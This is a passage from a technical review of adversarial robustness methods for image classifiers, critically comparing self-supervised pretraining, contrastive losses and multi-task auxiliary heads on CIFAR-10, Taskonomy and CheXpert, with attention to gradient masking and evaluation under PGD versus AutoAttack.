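| Average of all three networks | 86.04 | 54.64 | 3 |

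Without the diversity term, joint pretraining does worse than Selfie or rotation prediction alone. Adding the term raises robust accuracy by 2.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues searched over values of λ, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best one.

Joint pretraining classifies 117 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack than Selfie pretraining does, but 302 fewer without an attack. This is a poor trade-off compared with raising β in TRADES, which gained Zhang and colleagues about two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, though on a different network.

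Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, tested joint pretraining on a ResNet-18. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the jointly pretrained network reached 51.52% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 49.89% for a network pretrained with supervised adversarial training, and it kept a similar lead under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was also 1.3 points higher, so the loss of clean accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw may not be typical. When the body was frozen and a linear classifier was trained without an attack, the jointly pretrained network reached only 18.22%, compared with 44.40% for the supervised one. Fan and colleagues attribute such losses to the mismatch between the pretraining task and classification.

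Averaging predictions gives a larger gain and doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Combining the rotation and Selfie networks adds 2.8 points to the best single network, and the jigsaw network adds another 0.8. But every prediction requires running three networks, and fine-tuning takes 144 epochs in total. A fair comparison also requires PGD to attack the averaged prediction. The main paper doesn't describe this step, but judging by the transfer table, attacking only one network would probably have left accuracy closer to 60%.

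Most importantly, the paper does not compare against three networks that start from random weights. If averaging those also added three or four points, the second half of the improvement over the baseline would not come from self-supervision. A comparison with three networks pretrained on the same task would have separated the benefit of using different tasks from the benefit of averaging.

### Pretraining compared with co-training

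Chen and colleagues compared adversarial rotation pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning, with the co-training method of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pretraining gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy and 0.74 points less robust accuracy. The pretrained network scored 85.66% on clean accuracy and 50.40% on robust accuracy, so the co-trained one must have scored about 83.7% and 51.1%. This implies that co-training raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points over the same baseline, which is between the 5.6 points reported by Hendrycks and colleagues and the 0.9 points in Kucer and colleagues' repeated runs.

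The pretrained network also did better, by 1.03 to 6.53 points, on all 12 "unforeseen attacks", which were not used to train either network. The term may cover ordinary image corruption, since Jiang and colleagues use it for 19 types of change that include fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. If the 12 attacks are of this kind, the result is less surprising. Kucer and colleagues found in their experiments that accuracy on corrupted images tracked clean accuracy, so we would expect the network with the higher clean accuracy to do better.

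An obvious next step is to use both methods, but Kucer and colleagues found that pretraining added nothing when the joint attack followed it.

### More unlabelled images

Self-supervised pretraining could in principle use far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Chen and colleagues took sets of 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images in the same ten classes from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They pretrained adversarially on each set and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

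| Pretraining images | Clean, full | Robust, full | Clean, partial | Robust, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 85.29 | 49.64 | 65.65 | 30.00 |
| 50,000 | 85.26 | 49.66 | 66.87 | 30.42 |
| 150,000 | 85.18 | 50.61 | 67.73 | 30.24 |

Only clean accuracy with partial fine-tuning grows by more than a few hundredths of a point with every increase in pretraining images, although Chen and colleagues describe steady growth in both clean and robust accuracy. With full fine-tuning, using five times as many images raises robust accuracy by 0.97 points, about the typical difference between two runs. Even the network pretrained on 150,000 images does no better than the Selfie network, which was pretrained on only the CIFAR-10 training set. With partial fine-tuning, all three networks are less robust than any in the main grid. Pretraining on more unlabelled images of a similar kind therefore does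 little to improve robust accuracy here.

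## Contrastive losses beside the classification loss

A contrastive loss can replace a rotation or jigsaw task as the second loss in adversarial training. Most such methods use class labels to decide which images belong together, so they are only loosely self-supervised. In the most useful ablation on CIFAR-10, adding a contrastive term raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points, but by only about half a point when training already included a TRADES-style term.

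### Features that hide the transformation

The combined objective has the same form as before:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}(x',y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{con}}(z,z',\dots)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, and z and z′ are the feature vectors of the clean and attacked images, usually from the penultimate layer. The dots stand for the features of other images in the batch.

A contrastive loss trains the network to produce features that stay the same under a transformation, while rotation prediction needs features that show which rotation was applied. If a contrastive loss made features fully invariant to rotation, an upright cat and an upside-down cat would have identical features, and a rotation head could only guess. The contrastive methods below avoid this conflict because they use the adversarial attack as the transformation.

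This makes the link to robustness more direct than the argument about shape. If an attack can't move an image's features, it can't change the predicted class. The choice of transformation matters a great deal. In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with a contrastive loss on ordinary augmentations, without adversarial examples. The network reached 93.80% clean accuracy and 0.0% under a strong PGD attack.

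If the features are too invariant, an attacker could alter an image until it shows a different object without changing the classifier's prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a separate term to defend against these invariance attacks.

### The loss for one anchor

Suppose the anchor is a clean photograph of a cat. Its positive, the example it should resemble, is the attacked copy of the same photograph. The two negatives are a dog and a ship. Let the cosine similarities to the anchor be 0.8 for the attacked cat, 0.7 for the dog and 0.3 for the ship. With the temperature of 0.07 that Bui and colleagues use, the loss is

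$$-\log\frac{e^{0.8/0.07}}{e^{0.8/0.07}+e^{0.7/0.07}+e^{0.3/0.07}}\approx-\log\frac{91{,}900}{91{,}900+22{,}000+73}\approx 0.22$$

If a stronger attack lowers the first similarity to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.65. The dog contributes about 300 times as much to the denominator as the ship, so training pushes the dog away about 300 times as hard. At this temperature, only negatives that are already close to the anchor matter much.

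A contrastive loss without labels would treat every other image in the batch as a negative. In a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, about 13 of the others share the anchor's class, so the loss would push images of cats apart while the classification loss pulls them together. Bui and colleagues use the labels to treat these same-class images and their attacked copies as positives too, and average the loss over all positives.

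### Near negatives and repeated attacks

An earlier method compares only three images at a time. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks move an image's features towards those of the wrong class, and added a triplet loss to counter this:

$$\big[D(z'_a,z_p)-D(z'_a,z_n)+\alpha\big]_+$$

The anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is a clean image of another class. D is one minus the cosine similarity, and the brackets set negative values to zero. With the similarities from the cat example and a margin α of 0.2, using the dog as the negative gives a loss of 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1. Using the ship gives 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the loss is set to zero and the network learns nothing from that negative.

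Mao and colleagues therefore choose the nearest negative in a small batch. They use the labels to form the triplets, and PGD attacks only the classification loss. Their comparison on a Wide ResNet includes adversarial logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of the clean and attacked copies of an image but uses no negatives. All figures are accuracies in percent. In the last column, PGD starts from 20 random points, and an image counts as robust only if all 20 attacks fail.

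| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 |
| Logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 |
| Triplet, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 |
| Triplet, nearest negative | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 |

Restarts reduce the gain from 4.2 points to 0.3 with random negatives, from 2.8 to 0.8 with logit pairing, and from 5.9 to 4.8 with the nearest negative. Pulling similar images together therefore seems to add little robustness here unless the loss also pushes the closest wrong class away.

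The improvement is much smaller in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet loss raises accuracy under attacks with restarts by 1.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.55 points.

Mao and colleagues write that they used the same architecture and hyperparameters as Mądry and colleagues. The baseline's clean accuracy matches, to two decimal places, that of the adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, so the baseline may be the published network rather than a newly trained one. If so, the comparison also reflects any differences between the two training runs. AutoAttack did not exist yet, and 20 restarts of the same attack can't replace it because they all use the same loss.

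### What TRADES already does

TRADES also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked copies, so a contrastive loss could be a more complicated way to get the same effect. Mao and colleagues mention TRADES as concurrent work but don't compare against it. Linear interpolation between the published TRADES results for β = 1 and β = 6 gives about 54% accuracy under PGD-20 at a clean accuracy of 86.21%, which is 2.4 points more than the triplet loss achieved. The training set-ups differ, but this comparison gives no reason to prefer the triplet loss.

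*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training alone brings clean and attacked features closer together, in both supervised and contrastive learning. This is another reason to expect overlap, since a contrastive loss then has less distance left to close between those features.

Pushing different classes apart could still help. Bui and colleagues measured distances between features and found that adversarial training brings images closer together both within a class and between classes. They argue that robustness depends on the ratio of within-class to between-class distance, which a contrastive loss should lower.

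Their figures support only a loose relationship between the ratio and accuracy under PGD. An earlier method of theirs has nearly the same ratio as adversarial training, 0.63 against 0.64, but is 3.4 points more accurate. The contrastive loss lowers the ratio to 0.49 but raises accuracy by only another 1.2 points.

Bui and colleagues test the overlap directly in an ablation that adds the contrastive loss, a KL term like the one in TRADES, or both to adversarial training. PGD takes 250 steps here, and all figures are in percent.

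| Loss | ResNet-18, clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.75 | 52.95 | 48.81 | 84.93 | 55.04 | 51.12 |
| With contrast | 85.02 | 53.40 | 50.31 | 87.70 | 54.05 | 52.80 |
| With KL | 83.73 | 53.00 | 49.39 | 85.96 | 54.76 | 51.87 |
| With both | 84.54 | 54.29 | 49.66 | 87.12 | 55.93 | 52.53 |

Without the KL term, the contrastive loss raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.7 on the Wide ResNet. With the KL term, it adds only 0.3 and 0.7 points, which is within the range expected from chance differences between training runs. Using both terms is slightly worse than using the contrastive loss alone, so their benefits clearly overlap.

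On the Wide ResNet, adding the contrastive loss lowers accuracy under PGD by 1.0 point but raises it under AutoAttack by 1.7 points. Gradient masking would produce the opposite pattern. A test with PGD alone would have ranked the networks trained with and without the contrastive loss in the wrong order.

The clearest benefit is in clean accuracy, which the contrastive term raises by 2.3 and 2.8 points. Part of this gain may come simply from training on clean images. Bui and colleagues removed the classification loss on clean images from their experiments with these larger networks to match published training recipes. If the ablation's baseline follows the same recipe, it never trains on clean images, while the contrastive and KL terms both use them. Restoring the classification loss on clean images without either term would have been a useful control.

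In the ResNet-20 experiments, the baseline classifies clean images. Adding only the contrastive loss lowers accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.1% to 34.7%, while adding only the KL term raises it to 40.0% and adding both raises it to 40.9%. These figures come from only 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

Bui and colleagues then restrict the pairs to negatives that the network currently assigns to the same class as the anchor and positives on which its predictions agree with the anchor's. By the end of training, this leaves about 11 positives and 14 negatives per anchor instead of 26 and 229. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises to 42.0%, or 11 more images classified correctly out of 1,000. A larger weight on the KL term gives 42.3% without any contrastive loss, but clean accuracy is then 73.3% instead of 75.5%, so here, too, the contrastive loss mainly improves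 the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

A comparison on the full test set gives a similar result. The published TRADES model has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the contrastive Wide ResNet has 87.70% and 52.80%. The contrastive network's clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher, and its robustness is almost the same. But Bui and colleagues copied the TRADES figures from a public leaderboard, so the training recipes differ. A 2021 method by Cui and colleagues on the same leaderboard is slightly better than the contrastive network on both measures.

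### Higher accuracy with an attack than without

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, use a contrastive term that only pushes examples of different classes apart. For each image, they take an image of another class and attack it until the network tends to confuse the two. If the network predicts the same class for both, the loss is the square root of the product of the two probabilities it gives that class.

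In the chosen setting, only the probability for the attacked negative produces a gradient. The term therefore trains the network not to mistake an attacked dog for a cat, for example, which is close to ordinary adversarial training with a second, targeted attack. A fair baseline would also have trained on two adversarial examples per image. Like the methods of Mao and Bui, this one uses class labels to choose pairs.

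The second part of the method, reverse attention, multiplies each feature by the last layer's weight for the predicted class (or the true class during training). A ResNet-18 adversarially trained with both parts reached 85.10% accuracy on clean images and 89.03% under 40-step PGD.

True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. PGD was evidently failing to find adversarial examples, and AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy to 59.15%. Reverse attention likely caused PGD's failure. When Zhou and colleagues added it to trained networks without changing any weights, accuracy under PGD rose by 18 to 31 points. It probably made the gradients less useful to the attack rather than making the networks more robust.

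Zhou and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that target the scores computed before reverse attention as well as the final ones. Under adaptive PGD, accuracy fell from 89.03% to 54.43%. Under adaptive AutoAttack, the full method beat TRADES by only 0.74 and 1.20 points on two Wide ResNets. So even AutoAttack with its standard settings can greatly overstate the robustness of a method that changes how the network computes its output.

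The contrastive term by itself raised the accuracy of a TRADES network by 5.8 points under PGD, but by only 2.3 points under C&W, an attack that compares logits instead of using the cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for this version, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is real.

### Contrast inside the attack

In the methods described so far, the contrastive loss affects only the weight update. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, also include it in the attack. Their method, WSCAT, extends the TRADES objective:

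$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+\beta L_{\text{con}}(z',z)\Big]$$

The argument is that an ordinary attack may disturb only some of the fragile features a network relies on. For example, it might change a handwritten digit's colour but not its size, so the network can still use size. Maximizing the contrastive loss moves the attacked image's features away from those of all images the network assigns to the same class. Both terms of this attack push the image away from its class, whereas the two goals of the joint attack on class and rotation can conflict.

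Zhang and colleagues support this by showing that WSCAT's attacks make an image's features less similar to the original's than TRADES's attacks do. This is weak evidence, because WSCAT's attack explicitly maximizes a loss that increases as the features become less similar.

WSCAT treats images with the same predicted class as positives. The classifier learned its predictions from labels, but the contrastive term needs no labels itself, so it can use unlabelled images. The CIFAR-10 experiments use 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, apply early stopping to every method, and repeat the random split three times. The table gives accuracies in percent. RST, an earlier method, trains a standard classifier to guess the missing labels and then uses the TRADES loss.

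| Method | Source of missing labels | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None, labelled images only | 58.95 | 28.09 | 25.44 |
| WSCAT | None, labelled images only | 62.82 | 34.53 | 30.00 |
| RST | Standard classifier | 73.22 | 46.10 | 42.94 |
| WSCAT | Standard classifier | 76.65 | 53.75 | 48.00 |
| WSCAT | Semi-supervised classifier | 80.93 | 58.52 | 52.23 |

The full WSCAT method scores 9.3 points higher than RST under AutoAttack, but 4.2 of those points come from better guesses of the missing labels. The other 5.1 are close to the 4.6 points that WSCAT gains over TRADES when both use only labelled images. Both gains are far larger than those over a KL term in the ablation by Bui and colleagues, which used all the labels. This may be because a regularizer helps more when labels are scarce, as Jiang and colleagues found for pretraining. Another possible reason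 is that WSCAT also uses the contrastive loss in its attack.

Zhang and colleagues also tested WSCAT with a strictly self-supervised contrastive term. With each image's own clean copy as the only positive, accuracy fell from 58.52% to 54.58% under PGD, but only from 52.23% to 51.20% under AutoAttack. Choosing positives by the guessed labels gave 50.77% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the label-free version. On CIFAR-100, guessed labels did about a point better than the label-free version, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, all three choices were within 0.3 points of each other. Class information in the contrastive term therefore matters much less here than the concern about pushing apart images of the same class would suggest, perhaps because the classification loss already keeps them together.

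## Auxiliary tasks treated as multi-task learning

A classifier with a rotation head is a small example of multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks from the same images. In 2020, researchers argued that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. If so, almost any auxiliary task should make a classifier more robust, but experiments with stronger attacks don't support this. The best CIFAR-10 result in this line of work, a robust accuracy of 56.21%, was measured against a ten-step PGD attack, and the network also needed an auxiliary task made from the class labels.

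### Why the gradients of several tasks partly cancel

The argument comes from Mao, Gupta and colleagues, several of whom had earlier added a triplet loss to adversarial training. Their paper, *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An attacker with a small ℓ2 budget ε who follows this gradient raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length, so a shorter gradient makes the loss harder to raise.

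Suppose a network has M tasks and the attacker wants to raise the average of their losses. If rᵢ is the gradient for task i, the attacker follows the average of these gradients, R. Its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[r_i\cdot r_j]\Big)$$

The first sum has M terms and the second has M(M − 1)/2. In the simple case where all gradients have a mean of zero and a mean squared length of σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this becomes

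$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}$$

If the M tasks are uncorrelated, the length shrinks as 1/√M, so four tasks halve it. With a correlation of 0.5, four tasks only reduce it to 79% of its single-task value, and adding more tasks can't bring it below about 71%.

The result depends on the gradients having similar lengths. Two uncorrelated gradients of lengths 1 and 4 have an average of length √17/2 ≈ 2.1, so adding the second task roughly doubles the vulnerability. Mao and colleagues observed this problem in a network for indoor scenes. The joint gradient generally shrank as they added tasks, but not when they added depth estimation, whose outputs have no upper limit and can produce very large losses.

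### An attacker can ignore the second task

The derivation describes an attacker who wants to raise all the losses together. That fits semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, because each pixel counts as a task and an attacker has to change many of them. In image classification with an auxiliary task, however, the attacker only has to change the class. The attacker can raise the class loss by about ε times the length of the class gradient r₁, a product that doesn't include the other tasks' gradients.

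When the two tasks' gradients, r₁ and r₂, are uncorrelated and equal in length, a joint attack moves the image along r₁ + r₂. This raises the class loss by only 71% as much as a direct attack would, because part of the perturbation budget goes to raising the second head's loss. A network can therefore look more robust under a joint attack even though its class prediction is as fragile as before.

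An auxiliary task protects the class prediction only if training on it changes the shared body in a way that shortens r₁ itself. The derivation gives no reason to expect this, so the evidence has to come from experiments that attack one task alone.

### Experiments with one task under attack

Mao and colleagues trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and added depth estimation, image reconstruction or both as auxiliary tasks. They attacked the networks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and measured mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, which is about 48% on clean images. Auxiliary tasks raised mIoU from 10.15% to 11.22% under 100-step PGD, and from 5.04% to 6.24% under Houdini, an attack that targets the overlap measure directly. These gains are about one percentage point, and the attacks still reduce mIoU by more than three quarters.

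The larger experiment uses Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues took each of 11 tasks as the main task, paired it with each of the other ten as an auxiliary task, and attacked only the main task. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 pairs, by 10.2% on average.

This count overstates the evidence, because they tried two weights for each auxiliary task and kept the one that did better under attack. If auxiliary tasks had no effect, the two networks and the baseline would be three draws from the same distribution. The better of the two networks would beat the baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. All ten pairs with the same main task also share one baseline, so a single baseline that was weak by chance could produce ten apparent improvements.

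Image reconstruction is the most clearly self-supervised of the 11 tasks, because the image is its own label. It helped nine of the other ten tasks, but it raised the segmentation score under attack only from 13.36% to 14.11%.

These networks had standard training, but a smaller Cityscapes experiment used adversarial training. In that experiment, depth estimation, which needs extra labels, raised mIoU under the Houdini attack from 17.05% to 19.45%, while image reconstruction, which doesn't, raised it only to 17.36%. The multi-task networks also had an advantage unrelated to their tasks, because the published algorithm updates their weights twice per batch, once on an attack against segmentation and once on a joint attack, but updates the single-task network only once.

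### "A false sense of robustness"

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) tested the claim more widely in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They trained 935 multi-task networks on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and attacked them with 25-step PGD at 8/255, twice the earlier perturbation budget. They concluded that blindly adding or weighting auxiliary tasks gives "a false sense of robustness".

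Their results agree with those of Mao and colleagues for ℓ2 attacks, the norm the derivation assumes. They found no reliable benefit under ℓ∞ attacks with budgets above 4/255. Larger networks did worse. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks based on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

The two groups measure vulnerability differently, which could explain some of the disagreement. Ghamizi and colleagues divide the increase in error under attack by the error on clean images. A network whose error rises from 0.2 to 1.0 has a vulnerability of 4. A network whose error rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a vulnerability of 7, although its error is lower both with and without the attack. An auxiliary task that improves clean performance can therefore make a network look more vulnerable.

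Their detailed results cover five tasks and all 20 pairs of a main and an auxiliary task. With equal weights, the auxiliary task lowered vulnerability in 11 pairs under PGD and in 9 under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Both counts are close to the 10 one would expect if auxiliary tasks made no difference.

Ghamizi and colleagues then used weights that earlier researchers had tuned for clean performance, and these seemed to help a great deal under PGD. The table shows relative vulnerability (lower is better) when the attack targets only the main task.

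| Main task | Auxiliary task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, tuned | APGD, equal weights | APGD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | None | 5.61 | – | 23.88 | 23.19 |
| Depth | Segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Edges | None | 22.57 | – | 81.77 | 68.06 |
| Edges | Segmentation | 12.93 | 6.44 | 135.4 | 125.8 |
| Edges | Depth | 19.29 | 5.50 | 171.8 | 78.65 |

Tuned weights cut the vulnerability of depth estimation from 5.74 to 1.25 under PGD, but make almost no difference under APGD, a stronger attack. For edge detection, even with equal weights, every auxiliary task appears to help under PGD but hurts under APGD. PGD evidently missed adversarial examples on these networks. A single-task network has no task weights to tune, so the gap between its two results, 81.77 and 68.06, gives some idea of how noisy these figures are.

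The paper also proves a bound on how much a new task can increase vulnerability. The bound depends on the gradient lengths of the new task and the most vulnerable existing one, and Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. But an upper bound on the increase also holds when vulnerability falls, so it doesn't contradict the earlier derivation. Their measurements are more persuasive evidence for their conclusion. Across four combinations of tasks, most of the increase in vulnerability came from adding segmentation, as one would expect if its gradient is longer than those of the other tasks.

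### Sharing layers also shares weaknesses

The auxiliary task can help the classifier only through the layers they share, but those layers also let an attack on one task damage another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, varied the amount of sharing in networks that perform segmentation, depth estimation and prediction of surface normals (the direction each surface faces) on indoor scenes. They attacked one task with APGD and divided the average damage to the other two by the damage to the attacked task.

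| Task attacked | Separate networks | All body layers shared |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |

A perturbation that raises two losses at once must follow a direction their gradients have in common. The correlation ρ therefore probably rises as tasks share more layers, which weakens the cancellation Mao and colleagues rely on. Rotation heads are an extreme case because they usually share every layer but the last.

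But more sharing doesn't always increase the total damage. On a second dataset with five tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that PGD did more damage to the fully shared network than to separate networks for three of the five targets, and less for the other two.

They also trained the fully shared network adversarially. Training against all three losses gave slightly better protection than training against only the loss that the test attack targets. When the attack targeted segmentation, for example, the average damage was 13.2% instead of 14.7%. Kucer and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when the training attack included the rotation head. But the damage is averaged over all three tasks, so training against all three losses may have helped mainly by protecting the two tasks that the test attack didn't target.

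### A formula for two tasks

Two years after warning about auxiliary tasks, Ghamizi and some of the same colleagues proposed a defence based on them, Guided Adversarial Training (*GAT*; Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It combines adversarial training with auxiliary heads, a penalty on the tasks' gradients and automatic loss weights.

They start with a network that has two tasks, weighted α₁ and α₂, and an attacker who targets both:

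$$\text{vulnerability}\ \propto\ \sqrt{1+\frac{2\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}{\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2+\alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2}}$$

With equal weights and variances of 1, the right-hand side is √(1 + Cov), which equals 1 for a covariance of 0, 1.22 for 0.5 and 0.71 for −0.5. Compared with unrelated tasks, the attacker gains 22% when the two gradients tend to agree and loses 29% when they tend to conflict.

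These factors don't compare two tasks with one, because the proportionality leaves out a factor of √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), which depends on the weights. If both weights are ½, the vulnerabilities relative to a single task are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50. If both are 1, they are 1.73, 1.41 and 1.00. Adding the losses instead of averaging them doubles the apparent vulnerability without changing the network. Like the earlier derivation, the formula also describes an attack on both tasks, whereas GAT is meant to protect only the main one, and its training attack targets only the main task's loss.

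### The curvature penalty and the weights

GAT's penalty for a pair of tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ at an angle φ is

$$(1-\cos^2\varphi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}$$

For gradients of equal length, this simplifies to (1 − cos φ)². It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 at a right angle and 2.25 at 120°, so the penalty pushes the two gradients to agree. But the vulnerability formula gives a lower value when the gradients conflict. Ghamizi and colleagues don't specify whether the gradients in the penalty are taken with respect to the image or the weights. The penalty works against the formula if they are taken with respect to the image, and the formula doesn't justify it if they are taken with respect to the weights. Their main support for the penalty is a correlation of −0.86 that they found between this measure and robust accuracy among adversarially trained multi-task networks.

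The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes new loss weights for every batch. It finds the shortest weighted average of the losses' gradients with respect to the shared parameters. For example, if two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, MGDA gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A step against this average lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest average has length zero, no step can improve every loss, and training has reached a Pareto-stationary point.

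Treating auxiliary tasks as multi-task learning means treating all losses as equally important. GAT discards the auxiliary heads after training, so it doesn't really need a good compromise between classification and rotation prediction.

### Where the 56.21% comes from

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a ResNet-50. Besides rotation prediction and jigsaw, they include a task called Macro, which classifies each image as an animal or a vehicle. Its labels follow from the ten classes, so it adds no information and isn't self-supervised. The table gives accuracies in percent at 8/255, with a dash where the paper gives no value.

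| Auxiliary tasks | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49 | 39.09 | 27.01 |
| Jigsaw | 43.99 | 32.95 | 29.63 |
| Rotation | 56.51 | 36.13 | 13.82 |
| Macro | 73.70 | 48.38 | 32.54 |
| Jigsaw and rotation | – | 35.45 | – |
| Jigsaw and Macro | – | 16.13 | – |
| Rotation and Macro | – | 56.21 | – |
| All three | – | 28.24 | – |

Under PGD-10, training with either self-supervised task, or both, gives worse results than training with no auxiliary task. GAT transforms each image before passing it to the class head, and Kucer and colleagues found that this alone hurts performance. Rotation prediction helps only when combined with Macro, where it adds 7.8 points.

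It isn't clear how much of that would remain under AutoAttack, which Ghamizi and colleagues don't report for the 56.21% network. When AutoAttack replaces PGD-10, accuracy falls by 22 points with rotation prediction alone and 12 points for the baseline, and Macro's advantage shrinks from 9.3 points to 5.5. On a Wide ResNet, all three tasks lower accuracy under AutoAttack, from 36.29% to 34.44% with Macro, 25.72% with rotation prediction and 15.99% with jigsaw.

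Jigsaw's small gain under AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 is doubtful. The same network scores 23.00% under APGD alone, and AutoAttack includes APGD, so the network's accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher. The two tests may have used different images or settings.

A transfer experiment on networks with standard training also suggests gradient masking. Adversarial examples made against a single-task network fooled a network with a rotation head 84.55% of the time, while examples made against the rotation-head network fooled the single-task network only 37.95% of the time. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that multi-task networks have the same weak spots as single-task ones, but that these are harder to find with gradient-based attacks.

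### What the weights and the penalty contribute

With equal weights, accuracy under PGD is 20.25% for jigsaw, 25.43% for rotations and 32.16% for Macro, all below the 39.09% baseline. MGDA networks score 11 to 16 points higher under PGD than equal-weight networks, but lose 9 to 21 points of clean accuracy. For the MGDA network with Macro, removing the penalty lowers robust accuracy from 48.38% to 44.34% and raises clean accuracy from 73.70% to 83.47%.

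MGDA also sets the balance between clean and attacked images, so some of its gain may come from giving attacked images more weight, which does not require an auxiliary task. Applying MGDA to the baseline's clean and attacked losses would have tested this, but the paper does not include this comparison.

PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, is a better choice than MGDA for rotation prediction. With PCGrad, the rotation network reaches 41.59% accuracy under PGD, 2.5 points above the baseline, but its clean accuracy is still only 56.38%.

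Two other self-supervised tasks do better, perhaps because they don't alter the image. Reconstructing the image raises accuracy under PGD to 42.23%, and predicting a summary of its local edge directions raises it to 44.59%. Both also raise clean accuracy, to 85.11% and 83.39% respectively. There are no AutoAttack results for either task.

All these gains are relative to a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50v2, with adversarial training alone, reached 84.72% accuracy on clean images and 47.22% under PGD-20, a longer attack than the one used on GAT's baseline. Those figures are 10 and 8 points higher than GAT's baseline. GAT with Macro is only about a point more robust than Chen and colleagues' baseline, and GAT with image reconstruction is less robust.

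The comparison with eight earlier methods has similar problems. There, Chen and colleagues' pretraining scores 27.30%, far below the roughly 50% they published. The figures for TRADES and for Hendrycks and colleagues' method match, to two decimal places, those of networks trained with the Macro task in the GAT paper. These entries may therefore not represent the original methods.

### Chest X-rays

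Labelled data are often scarce in medical imaging, so a regularizer should help most there. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to detect one disease at a time. In their abstract, they report that robust AUC (also called AUROC, where 50% is guessing) rose from 50% to 83%. This result is for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, under PGD-10 at 4/255.

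The auxiliary task behind this result is predicting the patient's gender, with labels from medical records. The single-task network could barely detect the disease even without an attack, with a clean AUC of 58.76%. Adding the auxiliary task raises clean AUC almost as much, to 83.35%, so most of the improvement comes from learning to detect the disease at all. The same auxiliary task lowers robust AUC for edema, another lung condition, from 55.69% to 31.46%.

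Self-supervised tasks give more consistent results here. The table shows robust AUC in percent.

| Disease | No auxiliary task | Jigsaw | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50.00 | 63.81 | 78.32 |
| Edema | 55.69 | 70.47 | 52.59 |
| Pneumonia | 38.70 | 46.45 | 60.76 |

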